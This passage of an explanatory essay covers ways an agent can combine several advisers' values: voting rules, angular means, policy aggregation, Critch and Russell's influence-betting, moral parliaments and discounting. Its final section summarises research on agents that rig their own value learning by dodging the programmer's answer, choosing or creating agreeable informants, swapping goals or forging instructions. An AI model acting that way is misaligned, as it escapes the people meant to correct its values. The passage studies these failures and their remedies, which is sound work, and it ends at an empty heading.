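Chandak and colleagues tried the rules on answers to Moral Machine, the survey about driverless cars. Each respondent had answered only 13 questions, too few to train a model of that person, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the models vote on 100 decisions. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. It made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84% of the rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally among the countries and did better for the least satisfied ones.

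Chandak and colleagues chose dilemmas on which the countries disagreed, because the countries mostly voted alike on randomly chosen ones. Each country had one vote, regardless of its population. The experiment therefore shows that a combined model can follow the majority where views differ, but it gives little evidence of how often that would matter on the road.

Some organisations want a fixed scoring formula that anybody can inspect, not a rule that keeps track of who won last time. The obvious formula averages the weights that the advisers put on each feature of a project. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that this can leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. Suppose 60% of donors want as many visitors as possible at a reserve and 40% want as few as possible. The average still favours visitors, so it ranks every pair of reserves as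 the majority would.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each donor's weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. Here it lies 72° from the majority's direction and 108° from the minority's. If projects' features are spread evenly in all directions, two formulas at an angle of *θ* agree on 1 − *θ*/180° of pairs, so the angular mean agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. They prove that, for projects of this kind, the angular mean almost always gives every group at least its share in the long run.

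But a direction 72° away from "more visitors" gives most of its weight to a feature that neither side in this example cares about, so each side gets its share of agreement largely by luck. The method makes more sense when donors differ about several features and are not direct opposites. On three real datasets, including Moral Machine, people's weights were similar enough that every method did well, and the angular mean did better than the others only after Baharav and colleagues selected for disagreement.

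Chandak and colleagues suggest using proportional rules for moral theories too, as a workable version of the moral parliament. But a theory, unlike a donor, isn't owed a turn at deciding, so the agent should defer to a theory when the most is at stake according to that theory.

### Voting over whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) have people vote once, on the agent's entire policy. The method uses only the order in which each person's reward function ranks the policies, so it doesn't matter whether someone scores them out of 10 or 100.

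The difficulty is that 243 states and 6 actions allow 6²⁴³ policies, even without lotteries. Alamdari and colleagues therefore describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid called the occupancy polytope. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies she likes less, which is the chance that she would prefer this policy to one drawn at random from the solid.

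This makes it possible to apply familiar voting rules. The Borda count adds up everyone's ranks. The proportional veto core lets any 30% of the people, for example, rule out 30% of the policies. Max-quantile fairness finds the policy whose lowest rank from anyone is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always ranks above at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the others for everybody, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The program can find the best such policy by raising the required rank until no policy meets it for everyone. Finding the policy that is the most people's favourite is much harder computationally.

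In the experiment, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and different people cared about different warehouses. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means everybody does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's returns, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
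| Highest total return | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The comparison is biased towards the voting rules. Alamdari and colleagues gave people reward functions on very different scales, let the first two rules use the raw numbers, and then measured everyone's results on a scale from 0 to 1. Range normalisation would have removed the first two rules' disadvantage, and a rule that helped the worst-off person on the 0 to 1 scale might have done as well as max-quantile.

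Measuring by volume also makes the outcome depend on how the designers list the actions. If they list the school's two possible sites as separate actions, policies that build schools fill more of the solid, and everybody's ranks change. The Borda count has the same weakness when there is only one choice to make.

### Two grants, four approaches

The fund now makes one grant this year and one next year. Each goes to a clinic, a school or a wetland, and the fund can choose the same option twice. As before, each of the three advisers scores every project out of 10, and an adviser's score for a pair of grants is the sum of its scores for the two projects.

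| Method | Grants | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote each year | two wetlands | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Variance-SARSA | two schools | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Argument test, advisers ranked equally | two wetlands | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Argument test, Ana ranked first | two clinics | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional rules, approving favourites only | wetland, then clinic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional rules, approving any score of 6 or more | school, then wetland | 8 | 16 | 14 |
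| Max-quantile | one school, then a lottery | 13.1 | 13.4 | 10.2 |

Variance-SARSA repeats the one-shot result, because neither grant affects the other. Nash voting has no stable answer. Suppose each adviser votes only for her favourite, so Ana has 0.40 to divide between the two years, and Ben and Chloe together have 0.60. Ben and Chloe win both years if they outvote Ana in the first by less than 0.20. If they outvote her by more, she wins the second year, and if she outvotes them, she wins the first. Each side's best vote depends on the other's, which it has to guess.

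The argument test is no longer useful when nothing is uncertain. Each plan then has only one history, and each adviser attacks it once for every plan she prefers to it. The plan with two wetlands receives five attacks, the fewest of any plan, whatever the credences are.

The proportional rules give Ana a clinic, although their formal guarantee doesn't entitle her to one here, since 40% of two decisions rounds down to zero. The Method of Equal Shares also needs a back-up rule, because after the wetland is chosen, neither side has enough voting budget left to choose the second grant. But alternating between favourites can be worse for all three advisers than a compromise. Over four years, two clinics and two wetlands would give each adviser 20 points, while three schools and a wetland would give Ana 24, Ben 28 and Chloe 22. The rules can't find this compromise unless the advisers say they would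 accept a school.

Max-quantile does find it. Its policy is to build a school in one year and draw lots in the other, with a 64% chance of a second school and a 36% chance of a wetland. Each adviser prefers this policy to at least 61% of all possible policies. However, max-quantile's choice depends only on whichever adviser is least satisfied, so Ana's 40% share counts for no more than Chloe's 25%.

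Suppose that a school built this year would attract a sponsor, who would let the fund build both a clinic and a wetland next year. That plan is worth 18 to Ana, 16 to Ben and 14 to Chloe, so all three prefer it to a wetland followed by a clinic. If they approve only their favourites, the proportional rules that decide year by year will still start with the wetland and lose the sponsor. Chandak and colleagues note that voters can adjust their votes when one decision affects later ones. Ana could approve the school this year, but she would first have to work out what the agent would do next year.

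## Changing the advisers' weights over time

An agent that works for years keeps learning after it sets its advisers' weights. It may see whether the advisers' forecasts came true, find another of the founder's letters, or learn that one donor has gained a stronger claim to the money. Whether such news should change the weights depends on what the weights represent. If they are credences, they should change when the agent gets evidence about values. If they are donors' shares, they stay as the donors agreed, but donors who disagree about the facts may prefer an agreement under which the shares change.

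### Betting with influence

Critch and Russell (2017) give an example of such an agreement in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, by his own beliefs, also expects 27, so both prefer this policy to sharing. It is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

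A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Let *r* be Alice's weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice has a weighted value of 30*r*, giving it all to Bob 30(1 − *r*), and halving it 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives it all to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and halves it if *r* is between the two. When *r* is exactly 2/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Alice are equally good, so the robot could choose between them by colour. But then Bob never gets more than half, which is worth 20 to him. Likewise, Alice never gets more than half when *r* is 1/3.

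Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to change the weights as observations arrive. If adviser *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ, her weight after the agent has taken actions *a* and made observations *o* is proportional to

*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*o* | *a*),

where *P*ᵢ(*o* | *a*) is the probability she would have given to those observations, given those actions. At each step the agent works out each adviser's expected utility using that adviser's own beliefs, multiplies it by her current weight, and takes the action with the highest total. Every Pareto-optimal policy fits this description for some starting weights. If the starting weights are all positive, every policy that fits the description is Pareto-optimal.

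Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted value is now 27 for giving Alice the whole cake, 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it all to Bob, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If they had each been only 60% sure of the colour, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would then be worth 18, less than the 20 for halving it, so the robot would halve it. Both would prefer this, because a certain half is worth more to them than a 60% chance of a whole cake.

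The proof relies on the robot being able to choose between policies at random, which means that the pairs of expected utilities it can give Alice and Bob form a convex shape. Every point on the outer edge of that shape maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. An imaginary agent would maximise the same sum if it believed that a hidden coin toss had settled beforehand whether Alice or Bob was right about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. As observations arrive, the agent applies Bayes' rule and becomes more confident in whoever predicted them better. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

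### What the agreement assumes

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a demanding condition, because Alice ought to wonder what Bob has seen when she hears that he is 90% sure of green. In an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, Critch argued that people do start from different beliefs. They differ in genes and culture, and even well-read adults may have dealt only with people from their own culture. But these differences in belief might shrink if the people talked, and it would be wasteful to bet on something they could settle by talking. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) suggests that Alice might trade some of her weight for what Bob knows.

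The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy can be Pareto-optimal even if it serves one party and ignores the other. The parties still have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare the result with what they could get alone.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind, which crosses a grid representing a frozen lake. Its first adviser wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move will work. Its second wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks one move in five will slip to a neighbouring square.

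In a world where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. The second adviser had put the chance of eight successes in a row at 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the first adviser had been certain of them. These successes therefore made the first adviser's weight about six times as large relative to the second's. In a slippery world, the agent's first move slipped. The first adviser had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no number of successful moves could have restored it. Anyone who joins such an agreement should therefore avoid being completely certain of anything.

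Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing adviser expected to do at each step, by simulating 100 runs from that point according to the loser's beliefs. When every move worked, the second adviser expected to do well until the agent turned towards goal 1, and then expected much less. In the slippery world, the first adviser lost hope at the first slip. From then on the loser gains nothing by cooperating and may want to leave. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to honour them once the bets are settled. Two runs on a small grid can't show how willing real partners would be.

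### When good forecasts should not earn influence

Suppose that each year Ana, one of the fund's three advisers, thinks there is a 90% chance of a dry summer, while Ben thinks 60% and Chloe 30%. The weather doesn't affect any of the projects. If the fund follows Critch and Russell's rule, three dry summers in a row change the weights and the totals (with everybody marking out of 10) as follows.

| Dry summers | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Clinic | School | Wetland |
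|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 2.2 |

After the third dry summer, the fund builds a clinic instead of a school. If the advisers are donors, this is fine, because each of them expected to gain from the arrangement. In Critch and Russell's example, two people can likewise both be glad to bet $100 on the year Michael Jackson was born.

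If the advisers are employees recalling what the founder wanted, the result is absurd, because the founder's wishes don't depend on the weather. It is just as absurd if they represent moral theories. Critch calls it "a bit unnatural" to read the weights as beliefs about which values are correct. The hidden coin in the proof ties each adviser's beliefs about the world to her values, so evidence for one automatically counts as evidence for the other. But Ana can be excellent at predicting summers without being a good judge of what matters. Critch adds that many people feel they find answers to moral questions by observing the world, and that someone who followed the rule without realising it might feel the same way.

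The same arithmetic is correct when the observation is evidence about values, as the founder's letter was. In that example, the probabilities came from what each adviser says the founder valued, not from the adviser's opinion of the weather.

An agent that is looking for the right values should therefore keep two sets of weights, one for forecasts and one for values, as Gilboa and colleagues' theorem allows. Three dry summers should raise only Ana's forecast weight. A good forecasting record might count a little towards her values weight if it showed that she was careful in general, but the agent would need evidence that careful forecasters also report values more accurately.

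Using each adviser's own beliefs also brings back Mongin's problem of spurious agreement. X and Y both favoured the road into the valley, X because she expected a mine and Y because she didn't. Under Critch and Russell's rule the agent builds the road, and if the mine comes, X's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. X then has both the mine she wanted and more control over the next project. If Y is a donor who insisted on trusting her own forecast, she has little reason to complain, because she agreed to this. But an agent acting for somebody else should use the best forecast available, and according to any single forecast the road is a mistake.

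### Bargainers who see no point in finding out

Moral theories carry the opposite danger, that their weights won't change when they should. In the online essay *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario*, Wei Dai (2010) compares averaging over possible values with Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament. A commenter on the essay objects that a parliament places no value on information about which of its members is right. Suppose that pressing a button would shift votes between members according to evidence that nobody has yet seen. An agent can't expect evidence to move its credence in a particular direction, since it would then have moved its credence already. So no member can expect to gain votes from pressing the button, and none would give up much to press it, even though finding out what is right can be very valuable to the agent.

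In the fund's case, the members would do worse than ignore the button. Suppose the fund is about to build the school, and an inquiry could show for certain which adviser is right. The inquiry is worth 3.7 points to the agent, but Ana's delegates would oppose it, for the same reason that Rita's two theories of rational choice gave the oracle too low a value.

The thread also contains a remedy much like the one for Rita: each delegate makes predictions on the assumption that its own view is correct. Ana's delegates then expect the inquiry to find in her favour and the fund to build the clinic, which is 2 points better for them than the school. Ben's delegates expect to gain 4 points and Chloe's 6. All of them vote for the inquiry, and their gains, weighted by the agent's credences, come to 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.5 = 3.7, which is exactly what the inquiry is worth. The delegates can't treat every result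 as a victory, because Ana's delegates lose their seats if the inquiry finds against her.

With this remedy, Critch and Russell's rule becomes suitable for moral uncertainty. If the delegates bet their influence on the inquiry, each theory's weight is multiplied by the probability of the result if the theory is true, as in Bayes' rule. The agent must only prevent them from betting on unrelated events, such as the weather. However, it is hard to say what a moral theory predicts. The agent can fairly easily estimate how likely the founder would be to write a certain letter if Ana is right, but it is much less clear how likely philosophers are to come to accept an argument for utilitarianism if utilitarianism is true.

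In a reply to the essay, Toby Ord said that he and Bostrom never meant bargaining to replace averaging where averaging is possible. They intended it for cases where the comparison between views seems undefined, such as how much happiness on a utilitarian view is worth one broken promise on a Kantian view. An agent whose advisers share a unit can therefore calculate the value of an inquiry directly. Wei Dai was more hopeful and thought bargaining might be the right way to merge values in general.

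Bargainers can still welcome other kinds of information. London and Mohseni's arborist and baker both gained when they learned more about what they wanted from the orange. But neither was learning whether their own wishes should count, which is what an agent using a moral parliament needs to learn.

### Reopening the bargain

News can also change each party's bargaining position. Suppose Ana and Ben both claim a bequest, and a court is equally likely to award it to either of them. The winner can build their own favourite project, so without a deal each expects 5 points. If they agree now that the winner will build a school, Ana will get 8 points and Ben 6. But if they can renegotiate after the ruling, the winner will insist on their own favourite, so each again expects 5. Nash bargaining gives the same result, because the ruling changes what happens if talks fail.

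Before the ruling, a binding promise is worth 3 points to Ana and 1 to Ben. After the ruling, the winner loses points by keeping the promise: 2 if Ana wins and 4 if Ben wins. So they have to make the promise while neither knows who will win, and they need some way to enforce it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this argument to the United States and China. It supposes that each has an even chance of using advanced AI to gain control of 10,000 units of future resources, leaving the other with 1. It also supposes that each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. For each country, the gamble is only as good as having 100 units for certain, whereas an equal split would give it 5,000. The gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win, and the country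 that is ahead may eventually prefer to break the deal.

Early commitments are risky because people may bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests several safeguards. An agreement could run for a limited time; the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, provided for a review after 30 years. It could include a clause that cancels the deal if someone's reasoning was plainly bad given what they could have known, but not merely because they lost. Or the law could forbid people to stake more than, say, 10% of their future resources. With time limits, however, the parties may spend the years before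 a renegotiation competing for the stronger position.

It is harder to justify keeping an old bargain between an agent's own moral theories. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and doesn't know whether next year's budget will be small or enormous. On the first theory, value rises in proportion to money, so nearly everything at stake depends on how an enormous budget would be spent. On the second, the first few projects matter most. The theories' delegates agree that the first theory will control an enormous budget and the second a small one. The budget turns out to be small. The agent must now ignore the first theory, which it considers as likely as not to be true, and would have to go on ignoring it even if new arguments raised the agent's credence in it to 0.9.

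The agent could instead hold the delegates only to agreements they would have made if they had known what the agent knows now. The first theory's delegates would never have given up their share of the budget if they had known it was small. This approach frees the agent from its outdated beliefs about the budget, but the agent also loses the gain from the trade, which existed only because nobody knew how big the budget would be. An agent that decides everything afresh also risks the mistake in Gustafsson's example of the letter, where the agent followed a plan that was worse by every adviser's values.

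*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to make the parliament precise, discusses having the delegates agree on a policy for every possible decision before they know which decisions will arise. One contributor mentions that delegates might insure each other against losing influence when the agent's credences change, but thinks this would only complicate the model. For an agent that wants to find the right values, such insurance would be harmful, because it would preserve a theory's influence after the agent had found evidence against it. A sensible policy would let the agent keep promises about budgets and court rulings but would still adjust each theory's influence as the agent's credence in it changed.

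### Advisers with different discount rates

An agent can reverse its plans even when it learns nothing new. Suppose Ana and Ben now agree about how good every project is and disagree only about how much the future counts. Ana's discount factor is 0.9 a year and Ben's is 0.5. The agent gives them equal weight and can build either a clinic worth 10 in two years or a larger one worth 13 in three years.

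| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today: smaller clinic in two years | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Judged today: larger clinic in three years | 9.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Judged two years later: smaller clinic now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Judged two years later: larger clinic next year | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |

Today the agent plans to wait for the larger clinic. Two years later it averages again and builds the smaller one, though neither adviser has changed their mind. Ana always wanted to wait, and Ben never did.

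The reversal happens because Ben's steep discounting gives him only 0.25/(0.81 + 0.25), or 24%, of the influence today on a decision about what happens from the second year onwards. When the second year arrives, the agent restores his weight to 50%.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this problem is general. When people share a single stream of benefits but discount it at different rates, any rule for combining their preferences that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator will lead the group to make plans it later wants to abandon. The result assumes the group applies the same rule afresh at every date.

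An agent can avoid the reversal by multiplying each adviser's weight by that adviser's discount factor every year. Ana then has 76% of the weight after two years, so waiting is worth 0.76 × 11.7 + 0.24 × 6.5, or about 10.5, and the agent keeps to its plan. But after ten years Ana has 99.7% of the weight. Ben accepts this today because he values something ten years away only a thousandth as much as the same thing now. When those ten years have passed, he will care about it very much and have almost no say. The agent must therefore either break its plans or let the most patient adviser take control, and if Ben is a donor who can withdraw, he may do so once he has little say.

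Antony Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) shows how openness to changing one's mind can reduce disagreement. Its planners disagree about how much the future should count, but each thinks they might change their mind. Each therefore gives some weight to how good the future will be according to the views they might come to hold. Millner proves that such planners all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future.

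A simple version with two planners shows why. Let *V*_A and *V*_B be the value of the future from a given year onwards according to Ana and to Ben, and let *u* be the benefit in that year. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance every year of switching to the other's view. Then

*V*_A = *u* + 0.9 × (0.9 *V*_A′ + 0.1 *V*_B′)

*V*_B = *u* + 0.5 × (0.1 *V*_A′ + 0.9 *V*_B′),

where the dash marks the values as judged a year later. Both planners' valuations of a distant year include many possible histories in which they switched views, perhaps several times. The histories that count most are those spent largely with Ana's patient view, whichever view the planner started with.

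| Discount factor from one year to the next | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Now to year 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Year 5 to year 6 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Year 9 to year 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Long run | 0.82 | 0.82 |

By the tenth year, Ana and Ben almost agree about whether a benefit should come a year earlier or later, but they still disagree about how much the distant future matters compared with today. Ana values a benefit in year 10 at 0.17 of the same benefit now, and Ben values it at 0.023. Open-mindedness has raised its value to Ben more than twentyfold, but it is still worth about seven times as much to Ana.

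The rate they agree on also depends on how likely they think they are to change their minds. If the chance is 1% a year instead of 10%, the long-run discount factor is 0.89, and they take longer to converge on it. The argument does not apply to somebody who is certain of their view. It also assumes that planners should respect the views they may later hold, which is sensible if people change their minds for good reasons. If Ben expects to become more patient only because everyone around him will be, it is less obvious why he should defer to his future view now.

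### Past and future selves

A person whose values change is in much the same position as a fund with several donors. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) asks whether a decision should be guided by the values the person has now, those they will have when they feel its effects, those they hold for longest, or a mixture. He proposes a weighted average of the values of different selves, which can include past, present and future ones. This requires a common scale for the selves' values and a way to choose the weights.

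One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values directing her own work a little less than she values conformity, and the conservation job would suit her well. With her current values she would find police work frustrating, but the job would probably make her value conformity more. She would then be very slightly happier as a police officer than she would be as a conservation officer with her current values.

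Suppose that conservation is worth 8 and police work 4 by her present values, and that police work would be worth 8.2 by the values it would give her. If only her future values count, she should join the police. If her present values have weight *w*, police work is worth 4*w* + 8.2(1 − *w*). This is less than 8 whenever *w* is above about 5%, so even a small weight on her present values makes conservation the better choice.

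Giving all the weight to the future can also leave a person without a stable answer. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

If past values count, an agent may have a reason to do something it no longer wants to do. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has now lost all interest in music and wants to study physics. On the same day, she gets a place at university and an invitation to join a band. If her earlier values count for something because she held them for so long, she may have a reason to join the band. An agent can also use a binding promise to overrule its later values, much as a founder's written instructions can bind a fund for decades. Fernando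 can promise now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money.

The weights should depend on why the values changed. If Fernando comes to prefer his children because he has learned something about what charities achieve, or has thought of a better argument, then his later self is the better judge and his earlier view should get no weight of its own. The agent should treat the change as it treats a new letter from the founder. If his outlook will only drift with age, neither self has better evidence, and they are more like two donors who each have a stake in the money. Aneri's values would change because of the job she chose, so counting her new values fully would let her justify choosing the job with values it gave her.

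## Preventing manipulation by the agent and by the advisers

Like Aneri, an agent that learns its values from advisers can influence those values whenever its actions affect what the advisers tell it. The advisers can also influence what the agent learns, and each of them may get a better result by reporting false values.

### Cake or death

Armstrong studies manipulation by the agent with a puzzle named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent has credence 0.5 in a utility function that gives 1 point for each cake it bakes, and 0.5 in one that gives 1 point for each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which utility function is correct, and it will believe the answer.

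If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its present mixture of values. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one cake, worth 0.5 under the same mixture, or to hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth only 1 on average, so the agent avoids the question. Its mistake is to apply its present values to a cake that it would bake only after learning that cakes are what matters. The fund's advisers would undervalue an inquiry in the same way.

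The agent should score each result by the values that the answer supports. The cake is then worth 1 and the three deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2 on average, and the agent asks.

This agent still goes wrong if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5 each and the three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The flaw is that its credences change when it hears an answer but not when it predicts one. A commenter on *Cake, or death!*, an online essay about the puzzle, points out that the problem seems to disappear if each possible world specifies what would happen under every plan the agent might follow, because the programmer's answer is then a fact about the world even if nobody asks.

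Armstrong's own remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[*P*(*u* is correct | *a*)] = *P*(*u* is correct).

The agent can expect to learn a great deal, but it cannot expect any action to move its credences in a particular direction. For example, asking may move its credence in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally likely.

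Even this condition isn't enough when a statement mixes facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of the easier option or one of the harder option, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It will make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source will say that the harder option is the right one. The agent would then make one of the harder option, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet hearing the statement would leave its credence in cake at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easier". He concedes that this may be too strict to be useful, and that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies it.

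A harder version of the puzzle also lets the agent choose whom to ask. The world contains 100 Harrys, who all say "cake", and one Gertrude, who says "death". Before it asks, the agent will create 1,000 new people, in any mixture of Harrys and Gertrudes. If the agent finds deaths easier to produce than cakes, it can ask Gertrude. If its designers make it ask a random person, it can create 1,000 Gertrudes and raise the chance of hearing "death" from 1% to 91%. The Gertrudes would win a majority vote too. The agent could also refuse to ask anybody, or remove its own learning process.

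### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways an agent can interfere with its own learning. A learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability *P*(*R* | *h*), where *h* is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

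Σₕ *P*(*h* | *π*) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*,

is the same for every policy *π*, and remains so from any point the agent may reach. Otherwise it is riggable.

The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in. Writing *μ* for a possible environment, this means that

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*).

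Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a direction it chooses. But some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference between uninfluenceable and riggable learning processes with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the parents will give the same answer but the child doesn't know which, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

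Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents disagree.

Influence of this kind can reverse a goal. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

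Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process can be strange. When the child's parents answer independently and both favour banking, it can give the child a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. The child would then have a reason to do badly by the doctor's standard, which neither parent asked for.

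A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is sure to lose reward. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother scores 1 point lower than asking the father on both reward functions. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. An agent that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse on every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make such a choice.

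### An experiment with two parents

The test of the example used a grid of 12 squares. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

The standard agent averages the two reward functions until it visits a parent, then adopts the one that parent chooses. The "counterfactual" agent pursues the reward function its mother would choose for it if it went straight to her, whether or not it goes. Armstrong and colleagues counted the mother's answer as the correct one.

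| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its score as it sees it | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
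| Both say the same, but either answer is equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps getting information it already has. In the second, it again has the information already, but avoids being told because it would then have to settle for the stethoscope. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and is wrong whenever the parents disagree.

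The third result depends on the decision to count the mother as correct. If the father had counted as correct instead, the standard agent's true score would have been 5.2. So the experiment illustrates the definitions well, but it can't show which parent an agent should believe.

### Asking what people would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which is to define the reward function by something the agent can't influence. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was written. If the reward function is instead whatever somebody writes in an hour's time, the agent can forge the note. But if it is what somebody would have written in an hour's time had the agent never been switched on, forging the note is pointless, because a forged note is no evidence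 of what the person would have written.

Designers can apply this to any learning process by choosing a default policy and defining the correct values as those the agent would have learned by following it. The choice of default matters. If the fund's default is that the agent stays switched off, Ben never sees the nurses' contracts, so his score of 0 for the clinic stands. A better default would be to show all the advisers the same forecast and then ask for their scores. The agent would gain nothing by flattering Ben or hiding the contracts from him, since neither would change what he would have said under the default. With several advisers, as another commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggests, the agent should keep a single probability distribution over utility functions and revise it whenever it learns more about what any adviser would say.

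Armstrong and colleagues admit that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an unriggable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback, because being able to correct an agent later helps protect against the designers' mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

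### Making the agent indifferent

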